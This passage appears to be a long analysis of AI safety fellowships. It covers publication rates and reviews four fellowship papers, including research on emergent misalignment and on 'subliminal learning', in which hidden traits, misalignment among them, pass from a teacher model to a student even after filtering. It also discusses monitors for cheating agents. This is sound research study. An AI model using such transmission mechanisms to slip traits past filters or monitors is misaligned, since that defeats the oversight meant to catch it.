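| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | Not yet recorded | 12 of 87 (14%) |

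Across cohorts 5 to 8, 75% of the fellows who extended had published, compared with 59% of those who didn't extend. The median number of papers differed most in cohort 6, where it was three for fellows who extended and one for the rest. In cohorts 5 and 7, the two groups had the same median.

Two-thirds of the fellows who had published by then (134 of 203) had done an extension, which is consistent with fellows often needing more than the main phase to produce a paper. The other 69 published without one. The records don't give the date of each paper, so some of the 69 may have finished theirs in evenings and weekends after starting a new job.

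The figures have several problems besides the missing author. The tracker has 584 entries according to the page, but the rows in the page's table add up to only 382. The tracker may have a separate entry for each phase, so that someone who extended appears twice. If each of the 179 people who extended is counted twice, the total is 561, which is still 23 short. A second table on the page has slightly different numbers, with 18 of 26 for cohort 7.0 and 13 publishing fellows instead of 12 for cohort 9.0.

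What counts as a publication is also unclear. The analysis doesn't separate preprints from peer-reviewed papers, or papers that began at MATS from those that alumni wrote later on other subjects. An alumnus who started a PhD in 2024 and published during it in 2026 would presumably count. So the rates probably overstate how many fellowship projects became papers, especially in the older cohorts.

### Why the extension may not explain the gap

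A fellow with a promising result in week 12 is more likely to get a place in the extension, and more likely to publish with or without it.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose that 50 of 100 fellows finish the main phase with promising results and have a 90% chance of publishing, while the other 50 have a 50% chance. Suppose also that the extension makes no difference to anyone's chances. If 40 of the promising fellows and 20 of the others extend, the expected rates are

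extended: (40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 60 = 77%

did not extend: (10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5) / 40 = 60%

This is very close to the real gap between 75% and 59%, even though the extension in the example does nothing. It would be surprising if the real extension were useless, since it pays people to continue their research for months, but we can't tell from the table whether it is useless or very useful.

Some fellows who leave applied for the extension and didn't get it, while others left for a good job. Those who join an AI company may have no time to finish the old paper, or may do work that the company keeps private, so a low publication rate among them could reflect their success in finding jobs.

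The share of fellows in the tracker who extended also rose, from about half in cohort 5 to 78% in cohort 8. The group that left became smaller and probably less typical. This change in who leaves could fully explain a falling publication rate among them.

Cohorts are also hard to compare because older ones have had longer to publish. When MATS generated the analysis on 10 May 2026, fellows from summer 2024 had started almost two years earlier, long enough for several rounds of conference review. The cohort 9 main phase had ended only about six weeks earlier. The analysis lists these fellows as having had about six months to publish, but it was closer to four even counting from their first day in January. Their 14% is therefore weak evidence of how they will do. The 63% for cohort 8.1 will probably also rise, since fellows with a 12-month extension had not yet finished it.

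Fellows' earlier careers also matter, and some who publish after MATS were already publishing before it. In the same analysis, MATS used applications to predict which fellows would publish, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same small group used to build it. In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful single feature was the score that reviewers gave an applicant's existing publication record.

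### Fellows, teams or submissions

Other programmes report rates that look easy to compare with MATS's, but they often count different things.

In an advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. On a newer page, it says that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. The share may really have fallen, because the programme has grown from a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and its mentors may have less time for each fellow or may pitch riskier projects.

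The difference may also come from timing. The newer page invited applications until 18 October 2026, when fellows who had started in July still had about a month left. Suppose that 200 people had taken part and 130 of them, or 65%, had published. If 38 of the 200 were too new to have published anything, the rate among the other 162 would still be 80%. The wording has also changed from producing papers to publishing work. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and published work can include a benchmark or software. Anthropic could settle this by reporting a separate rate for each cohort a year after it ends.

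LASR Labs has reported acceptances both as a share of teams and as a share of submissions. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, wrote that four of the five groups in 2023 (80%) had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, wrote that NeurIPS accepted 50% of the spring 2025 cohort's submissions, including one for an oral presentation. This rate excludes teams that didn't submit to NeurIPS.

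An acceptance rate of 50% is about twice the usual rate at NeurIPS, which is impressive for authors who had been in the programme for a few months. But it must be based on a small number of papers. If all three of LASR's main-conference papers from 2025 came from the spring cohort, that cohort submitted six, and one different decision would have made the rate 33% or 67%.

For the same number of accepted papers, a programme built around teams will have a larger share of participants with a paper than one where people work alone. If 21 participants worked in six teams of three or four and had three papers accepted at NeurIPS, about half of them would have a NeurIPS paper. If the same 21 people had worked alone and got three papers accepted, only 14% would. A LASR paper should contain more work than a solo paper, though, because three or four people spent 12 weeks on it.

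Nanda's fellows have an unusually strong record. By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences, presumably including many of the MATS papers. By his account, almost all of his recent fellows had published at least one conference paper as co-first author, though he noted that many of the 30 MATS papers were too recent to have finished peer review. His fellows work in pairs, so two people share first authorship on each paper.

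His record isn't a fair standard for other streams. He is one of the most experienced supervisors in the field, he chooses fellows after watching them do a two-week research sprint, and many of them extend by 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second. Still, his record shows that newcomers can regularly get papers into top conferences with 1.5 hours of meetings a week, if they are good enough and have time after the main phase.

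A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of how common top-conference papers are across the whole programme. MATS analysed 106 responses, mostly from the 2024 and 2025 cohorts. Of these respondents, 68 (64%) had any publication and 35 (33%) had a paper at a top conference. Without cohort 8, which had only just finished its main phase, the figures are 77% and 40%. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because it thinks successful alumni were more likely to reply. However, it also counted missing answers as "no", which would lower the figures.

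| Group | Rate | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, cohorts 5 to 8 | 69% | Fellows | At least one tracked publication |
| MATS, 2024 extension | About 75% | Fellows who extended | Paper, blog post or code |
| MATS, 2025 alumni survey | 33% | People who replied | Paper at a top conference |
| Anthropic, earlier cohorts | Over 80% | Fellows | Produced a paper |
| Anthropic, all cohorts | Over 65% | Fellows | Published work |
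| LASR, 2023 | 80% | Teams | Accepted at a workshop or conference |
| LASR, spring 2025 | 50% | Submissions to NeurIPS | Accepted |

A reasonable guess is that around a third of new MATS fellows' projects will become main-conference papers within a year or two of the programme. None of the rates above measures this chance. The guess is lower than the survey figure, which is probably a little high and may include some papers unrelated to the fellowship. The chance of having something public, including a preprint or blog post, is much higher, perhaps two in three or better.

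MATS also publishes totals for the whole programme, which have grown quickly. It reported more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations in an earlier announcement, and more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations in a June call for applicants (MATS, 2026). The latest figures are about 220 papers and 631 participants, or roughly one paper for every three people. This is compatible with the 69% in the table because a paper with three fellows as authors gives all three a publication.

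### Would the papers have existed anyway?

In MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. These rates don't show what fellows would have written without the programme, which MATS also asked about.

MATS also reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If this means 78% of the roughly 49 respondents who had published anything, it is about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents. It can't mean 78% of all respondents, because that would be 56 people, more than had published.

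MATS also combines the answers "possibly" and "probably", which can mean very different things. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that their paper would never have existed without MATS can honestly answer "possibly". MATS would be responsible for about eight additional publications if all 38 people meant one in five, and about 30 if they all meant four in five.

Far fewer alumni thought MATS had sped up a publication. About a quarter said it had done so by at least a month, which is 12 people if the share refers to those who had published, or 17 if it refers to everyone. So alumni mostly credit MATS with their papers existing at all, and only sometimes with finishing them sooner. This makes sense for newcomers, since someone who would otherwise have stayed in a software job had no alignment paper to speed up.

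However, alumni may not have read the options that carefully. On a similar question about other achievements, one person who had organised two conferences reported that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, that it had sped them up by more than six months, and that they probably wouldn't have happened without it.

The survey covered the paper each person wrote, but not any other work it replaced. Many fellows could have spent those months on other publishable work. One alumnus, who had paused a doctorate to work on a completely unrelated subject at MATS, said that this had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. If their thesis research fell three months behind, the paper from the programme partly replaced another one.

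## Four projects and what later work made of them

Four well-known fellowship papers have been public long enough for other researchers to build on them or test them. They give evidence of what fellows' papers contain and whether the results last, which publication rates don't. Two appeared in 2024, from MATS and LASR Labs, and cover tools for examining a model's internals. The other two appeared in 2025, from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and cover surprising effects of training. All four are conspicuous successes, and two come from Nanda's stream, so they aren't representative of fellowship projects.

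### A readable copy of part of a network

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of thousands of artificial neurons. One neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so looking at single neurons rarely explains what the block does.

By 2024, many researchers were using sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Polish surnames. But an autoencoder describes the state at one point in the model, so it doesn't show how the MLP turns input features into output features.

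Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained networks called transcoders to imitate the MLP itself. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and learns to minimise

(error in predicting the MLP's output)² + λ × (total activation of its features)

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most features switched off. A larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate copy.

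Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects a later one. For two features at the same word, the direct contribution is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (fixed connection between the two features)

The connection between two features comes from the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once and use it for any text. Only the activation depends on the text. With autoencoders, they could only measure the connection on a particular text.

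In a blind comparison, the team judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, but the team mainly needed to show that transcoders were no worse. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or beat autoencoders on accuracy for a given number of active features. This comparison may favor transcoders, because the team lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate separately for autoencoders.

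The team also tried to work out what some features do without reading any text that activates them. They traced one feature back to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, and correctly guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations.

Two earlier groups had proposed the idea under other names without exploring it. The new method for finding circuits was largely based on a method for tracing features that Dunefsky had co-written in December 2023. The paper doesn't mention MATS, but Nanda lists it among his fellows' work. Dunefsky had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for many extensions after the winter 2023–24 main phase. That phase ended in March and the paper appeared in June, so the pair probably did at least the final writing in an extension. The record doesn't show which experiments they had finished by March. NeurIPS accepted the paper later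 that year.

About nine months after the preprint, Anthropic published well-known work that used a more complex kind of transcoder to draw attribution graphs, which map the internal steps behind a model's answer. Fellows at Anthropic then released open-source tools for making these graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders on models with up to 14 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest in the 2024 paper, and its method can trace an answer in a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders on a model that handles images and text, but its method still needs human experts to derive the final circuit.

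*DifFRACT* (2026) comes closest to repeating the original comparison, testing transcoders and autoencoders on an image-generating model. With identical training set-ups, transcoders did about as well as autoencoders or modestly better in all six configurations. This supports the 2024 result, though on a very different kind of model.

Dunefsky and colleagues treated attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as fixed and didn't explain how the model determines which words to draw information from. A much better-resourced team at Anthropic scaled up the idea without fixing this weakness. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Anthropic's attribution graphs also freeze attention.

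### Features that fail to respond

A few months later, a team at LASR Labs found a flaw in sparse autoencoders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" responds to every word that starts with S. Spelling is a good test because the right answer is always known.

One such feature responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A more specific feature for "short" responded instead, and it also carried the information about the starting letter. When the team removed that information from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling answer. They called the problem feature absorption.

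It happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features. Suppose A is active on 25% of inputs, and B on 5%, always together with A. An autoencoder that represents them separately has 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features active on average. If B's feature also represents A, then A's feature can stay off whenever B is present, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reconstruction is just as good, but A's feature now misses a fifth of the cases it should detect. The team trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this shortcut. When A and B occurred independently, it represented both correctly.

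Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had trained. This could be a serious problem for using a feature to detect deception, because the feature might not activate on certain kinds of deception. However, the team measured absorption only for first letters, and chose the thresholds for counting a case by inspecting examples. Their measure also stops working after layer 17 of the main model.

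The paper credits LASR Labs and has four equal first authors, the programme's usual team size. Joseph Bloom, the last author, presumably supervised them, although the paper doesn't list roles. Bloom and Chanin had already helped write SAELens, the software the team used to train its small autoencoder.

Most of the experiments used Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made autoencoders that Google DeepMind released around the start of August 2024. The team posted the first version of its paper in September, so unless it had early access to Gemma Scope, it ran those experiments in less than two months. Training hundreds of autoencoders would have been impractical for a 13-week project.

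The team kept working on the paper after the programme ended. The current version cites papers from December 2024 and 2025, and includes tests on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in late September 2024. LASR Labs advertises three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025 without naming them, and this is probably one of them. If so, it was accepted about a year after the preprint.

Absorption has since become one of the scores in SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests for comparing autoencoders. Bloom and Chanin co-wrote SAEBench, so this is partly the team's own follow-up and not independent confirmation.

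### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The finding worried safety researchers because a company that trained a model on one narrow task might also change its behaviour on others.

Two of Nanda's MATS fellows, Edward Turner (not Alex Turner of Team Shard) and Anna Soligo, wrote *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with three co-authors, including Nanda, to make the effect easier to study. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters,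 compared with 32 billion in earlier work. The share of coherent answers rose from 67% to 99%.

They also made the change to the model very small. They used LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns an addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank of the addition, and α sets its strength. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million numbers, but a rank-1 addition needs only 8,000. A single rank-1 addition was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The team also reported that the direction of this addition turned suddenly during training, and linked the turn to the point at which the model became misaligned.

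The preprint appeared in mid-June 2025, about four months after the discovery it built on. The main phase of MATS's summer program had barely begun, so the fellows must have done most of the work earlier, probably in Nanda's exploration phase and the weeks after it.

In *Thought Anchors*, another paper from the same group of fellows, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a model's written reasoning most affect its answer. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times without it, and compared the final answers. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations did. The analysis covered 20 pieces of reasoning on ten maths problems.

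The team used a language model to label these sentences in April and May 2025, and posted the paper in June. Here too, much of the work came before the main phase. According to the author statement, the two fellows did research, engineering and writing, and Nanda was the main supervisor. The statement credits Arthur Conmy, the other senior author, with proposing the resampling method, so a central part of the paper's method came from a supervisor.

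Bogdan and colleagues called their work preliminary. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) narrows the idea to cases in which a model goes along with a user's wrong answer. It finds at least one highly important sentence in 87% of these cases, but in only 13% of cases in which the model reasons correctly. In that setting, correct reasoning usually doesn't depend on a single sentence.

### Is emergent misalignment a mirage?

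Several groups have tested emergent misalignment with the MATS team's data or models. The most critical study is *An Emergent Mirage* by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), who trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse it, and the model then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again.

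Rao and colleagues then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They concluded that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggested.

That goes further than their results. The length difference came from safe answers they had generated themselves, and it affected their test of whether misalignment can be reversed. It doesn't explain why the MATS team's harmful data made models misaligned.

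They also failed to confirm the sudden turn. They saw a spike at about step 200 of the first round of training but found no link between it and the model's misaligned answers. This failure is more damaging because the MATS team had treated the turn as a clue to the mechanism. However, the paper seems to compare the spike in a rank-1 addition with misalignment scores from a separate rank-32 run. Unless the figure reference is a mistake, this is a weak test of whether the two events coincide. The test also covers only one model, so the result makes the sudden turn look doubtful but doesn't refute it.

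Other work supports the basic effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice with 168 questions outside those subjects, each asked eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's internal state before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would be affected.

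*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses the models that the MATS team released. It tests them by having a model predict the result of a coin flip that decides whether it gets a harmful or a harmless task. Ordinary chat models tend to predict the result that gives them the harmless task. Training on dangerous sports or risky financial advice reversed this tendency in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only weakened it in two larger Qwen models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, changed least. Larger models may be more resistant, but three models from two families are too few to tell.

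### A preference hidden in numbers

"Subliminal Learning" (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that visibly referred to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. Traits also passed to the student when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a harmless preference. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

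The finding matters because AI companies often train models on other models' output. If a teacher model has a hidden flaw, removing every visibly bad example may not stop the student model from learning it.

The preprint appeared in July 2025, about four months into the programme's six-month pilot, so a team that began with the pilot still had about two months for revision. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites the final version, which *Nature* published in April 2026, nine months after the preprint. The public record doesn't show how much of the extra work took place after the fellowship. Anthropic's description of the programme doesn't name the project's mentor.

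The sharpest criticism comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The original paper found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals by changing the rank of the LoRA adapter. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

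The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often a Qwen student model at rank 32 mentioned wolves after being trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Without this training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
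|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student model trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under that prompt, but almost never under the Qwen prompt. A safety test that used the wrong prompt would therefore miss the effect.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact, meaning a side effect of the training method, LoRA. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but they can't show that LoRA explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is a common way to train models, so a side effect of it could still cause trouble in practice.

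A later MATS-supported paper, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), traced the effect to a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour in a particular way. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal state in one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's state in nearly the same direction.

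They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they reset the direction in a trained student to its original value, more than half of the behaviour disappeared. They acknowledge that the rest is unexplained.

Their account also explains why students don't learn a preference for some animals. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly (a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). They learned no preference for the four animals whose vectors had no effect. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why a preference rarely passes between them.

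Blank and colleagues also found, as Nief and colleagues did, that training all the weights prevented the effect. But Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and Nief and colleagues did not.

By late 2026, other researchers had found related effects in other settings. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a trait through the scores a judge model gives its answers, even if it never sees text written by the judge. No transfer was detectable when the judge was built on a different model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) finds that students can pick up a teacher's hidden quirk and describe it when asked. Removing every example flagged as showing the quirk made no significant difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle because the strength of individual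 traits varies a lot, but finds that related traits tend to transfer together across models.

### What the teams started with

All four teams started with a question that someone else had already partly opened up, and with most of the tools they needed.

| Project | Origin of the question | What already existed | Preprint | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Two proposals that nobody had explored | Open models, autoencoder software, Dunefsky's tracing method | June 2024 | Extended to larger models and images |
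| Feature absorption | Signs that autoencoder features miss cases | SAELens and Gemma Scope | September 2024 | Revised by the team; now a benchmark score |
| Emergent misalignment | Betley and colleagues' discovery | Open models, LoRA, test questions | June 2025 | Effect reproduced; sudden turn in doubt |
| Subliminal learning | Research on training models on other models' output | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, open models | July 2025 | Effect reproduced; depends on training method and prompt |

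Subliminal learning was the least obvious of the four questions, but even there the fellows had help from people who knew the area well. Three of their co-authors, Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans, had helped discover emergent misalignment.

None of the teams had to train a large language model from scratch or wait months for data, which probably saved more time than long hours could have. Their speed therefore depended on years of earlier work by people outside the fellowships, such as those who built the open models.

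The teams' central observations have held up better than their explanations or the range of cases they covered. Other groups have reproduced both training effects, but the sudden turn in emergent misalignment is in doubt, and subliminal learning depends on conditions that the first paper didn't identify. One demonstration can show that an effect is possible, but finding out when it occurs requires testing many variations, such as the different ranks and prompts that Nief and colleagues tried. A team with a few months usually has to leave most of them out.

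The added depth came from Anthropic's interpretability researchers developing transcoders much further, the LASR team spending more time on its own paper, and university groups testing the two training effects. But a longer project wasn't always necessary. Blank and Bhatia's work on the mechanism of subliminal learning also had MATS support, so work supported by one fellowship programme helped explain what fellows in another had found.

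Outside researchers could do much of this quickly because the teams had shared their materials. Dunefsky and colleagues released their code, and Edward Turner and Soligo's team released data and trained models. Rao and colleagues could start from that data instead of rebuilding it from a description. For a fellow with a week left, preparing such a release may eventually add more depth to the work than running one more experiment.

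## Recognising and limiting the loss of depth

Depth is how thoroughly a paper investigates whether its main claim is true, when it stops being true, and why. A paper about one behaviour in one model can be deeper than a paper about AI deception in general. Readers can check for depth without knowing how many weeks the project took.

### Six signs of depth

| Sign | What to look for | What may be wrong without it |
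|---|---|---|
| Several model families | The main result in models from at least two developers | The effect may come from one developer's training methods |
| Strong simple baselines | A comparison with the cheapest method that might work, tuned with equal care | The new method may add nothing |
| Repeated runs | At least three runs with different random starting points, and the spread between them | The result may be luck |
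| Tests of other explanations | An experiment that would have come out differently if a duller explanation were right | The authors may have measured something else, such as answer length |
| An account of why the result holds | A prediction from that account, and a test of it | Nobody can tell when the effect will disappear |
| Maintained code | Code that reproduces the main graph, and someone who answers questions about it | Other researchers have to rebuild everything |

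A reader can turn these into a procedure that takes an hour or two:

1. Write the paper's main claim in one sentence.
2. Narrow the claim to the models and tasks that the authors tested.
3. Think of a simpler method and a duller explanation, and look for experiments that rule them out.
4. Compare the size of the effect with the spread between runs.
5. Find out how many ideas and settings the authors tried, and whether they repeated the successful test on new data.
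6. Look for a prediction that the authors made from their explanation and then tested.
7. Run the code for the main graph, or at least see whether anyone has answered reported problems.
8. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what is left.

A hypothetical paper reports that its new monitor "catches AI agents that cheat" 90% of the time. The experiments used only agents based on two sizes of Qwen, so they support a claim only about Qwen agents. An appendix shows that a second model that reads the agent's work catches 88%. Three versions of the monitor, trained from different starting points, scored 86%, 90% and 94%, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. For these two Qwen models, the monitor therefore works about as well as asking another model to read the agent's work, which is still useful to know but is less than the title claims.

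Not every paper needs all six. A paper showing that a surprising effect is possible may need only one model, if the authors repeat the experiment and rule out more ordinary explanations. A paper that offers a new method most needs good baselines. Readers of a mathematical paper should check the proofs and whether the assumptions fit real systems.

The six also take very different amounts of time. If a fellow's code treats the model's name as a setting, adding a second model family may take a day, while working out why an effect occurs can take longer than the rest of the project. A missing test that would have taken an afternoon is therefore a worse sign than a missing explanation.

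### When one idea in ten works

Fellows usually try several ideas and write a paper about the one that works. Suppose a fellow tests ten ideas once each, all ten are false, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a positive result. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one idea appears to work is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A fellow whose ideas are all false has a 40% chance of getting an apparent finding, but someone who reads only the resulting paper would think the risk of a fluke was 5%.

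Each prompt, model layer or scoring method a fellow tries counts as an extra attempt. With 40 independent attempts at a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%. A fellow with coding agents can run 40 variations in a few days. The chance is lower when attempts share data, because they are less independent, but fellows who don't count their attempts can't tell how high the risk is.

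The simplest protection is to test the successful idea once more, on new data, after fixing the method of analysis. A false idea then has to be lucky twice. The chance that the fellow ends up with a false finding that has passed both tests is about

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

Real projects include some true ideas. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are true, and that a test detects a true idea 80% of the time. The first round gives 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones on average, so 36% of the apparent findings are false. After a second test of the same size, 6.4 true findings and about 0.2 false ones remain, so 3.4% are false, but 1.6 true ideas have been lost in the second test. A larger second test would lose fewer.

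A fresh test also gives a better estimate of an effect's size. If ten versions of a prompt all raise refusals by five percentage points, and the experiment has a typical error of four points, the best of the ten will seem to raise refusals by about 11 points on average. The same prompt will average five points on new data, because the fellow originally picked it for having the luckiest measurement.

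Instead of running a second test, a fellow could require stronger evidence from the first. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per idea, the chance of at least one false positive among ten ideas is about 5%. But the stricter test needs larger samples for every idea, including the nine the fellow will drop. For a fellow who is exploring, a quick first test and a careful second one will usually take less time.

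Neither approach helps if the experiment has a built-in flaw. If the harmless examples are always longer than the harmful ones, new examples made in the same way will have the same problem, and the false result will pass again. Fellows need to test other explanations as well as repeat the experiment.

### Evidence on haste from structural biology

The effect of haste on quality is hard to measure in AI safety because papers differ so much. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where comparison is easier. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which records scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure how well the scientists did the work, separately from how important the protein is.

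Their theory is that scientists stop improving their work too early when they fear a rival will publish first. Important proteins attract the most rivals, so work on them should be the most hurried. To test this, Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

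| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins | About 2.5 months faster (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| Effect of competition, estimated by comparing two kinds of team | Over 4 months faster (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is likely instead of unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

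Controlling for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For the second row, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more important, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two slopes as the effect of competition. The effect on time is larger than the gap in the first row because the structural-genomics teams spent longer on important proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them.

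The third row comes from an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Half read that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and half that nobody was. Hill and Stein asked the biologists whether they would repeat key experiments, run supporting ones, review the code and the analysis, proofread the paper and search the literature. Those told about a rival planned to spend about a third less time on the project but planned nearly the same checks. Plans to repeat the main experiment and run extra ones fell by 5 to 10%. Respondents may have overstated how careful they would be under pressure. A wider version with 8,237 researchers in other sciences gave similar results in most fields, but it didn't include machine learning, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed it.

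Structural-genomics teams took an average of 0.6 years from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists, and their structures were slightly better on average. Their proteins were simpler and they often skipped writing a paper, but their record still shows that quick work isn't always poor. Fellows also face a different kind of pressure from scientists racing a rival, because they know when their fellowship will end and can plan their checks around that date.

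Hill and Stein also explain when rushed work has to be repeated. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed and covered only 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But improving a blurry protein structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. In their example, a careful team needs a year, while a hurried team takes six months and a second team then needs a full year to reach the same quality. Later scientists recovered most of the lost quality, but Hill and Stein estimate that those improvements have cost $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

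A fellow who is short of time should leave out whatever others can easily add. With two weeks left, checking the dataset is usually a better use of time than testing a fourth model. Another team can test that model in a day if the code is public, but if the dataset has a flaw, every result based on it has to be redone.

### Long grants that allow failure

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked at what scientists do when they have more time. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded biomedical researchers for five years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually ran three to five years, supported a project described in advance, and were hard to renew if the project failed.

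Azoulay and his co-authors compared about 70 HHMI researchers with roughly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, and compared each group's output before and after the HHMI appointments. HHMI funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI researchers also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

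It isn't clear how much of this came from the longer period. HHMI also provided more money and prestige, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. All the scientists were already successful, so they could probably make better use of freedom than someone on a first project. Even a three-year NIH grant lasts 13 times as long as a 12-week main phase. The study gives some reason to offer proven fellows a year or more, but it is little help in deciding whether a beginner should have 12 weeks or 20.

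### The pull towards quick experiments

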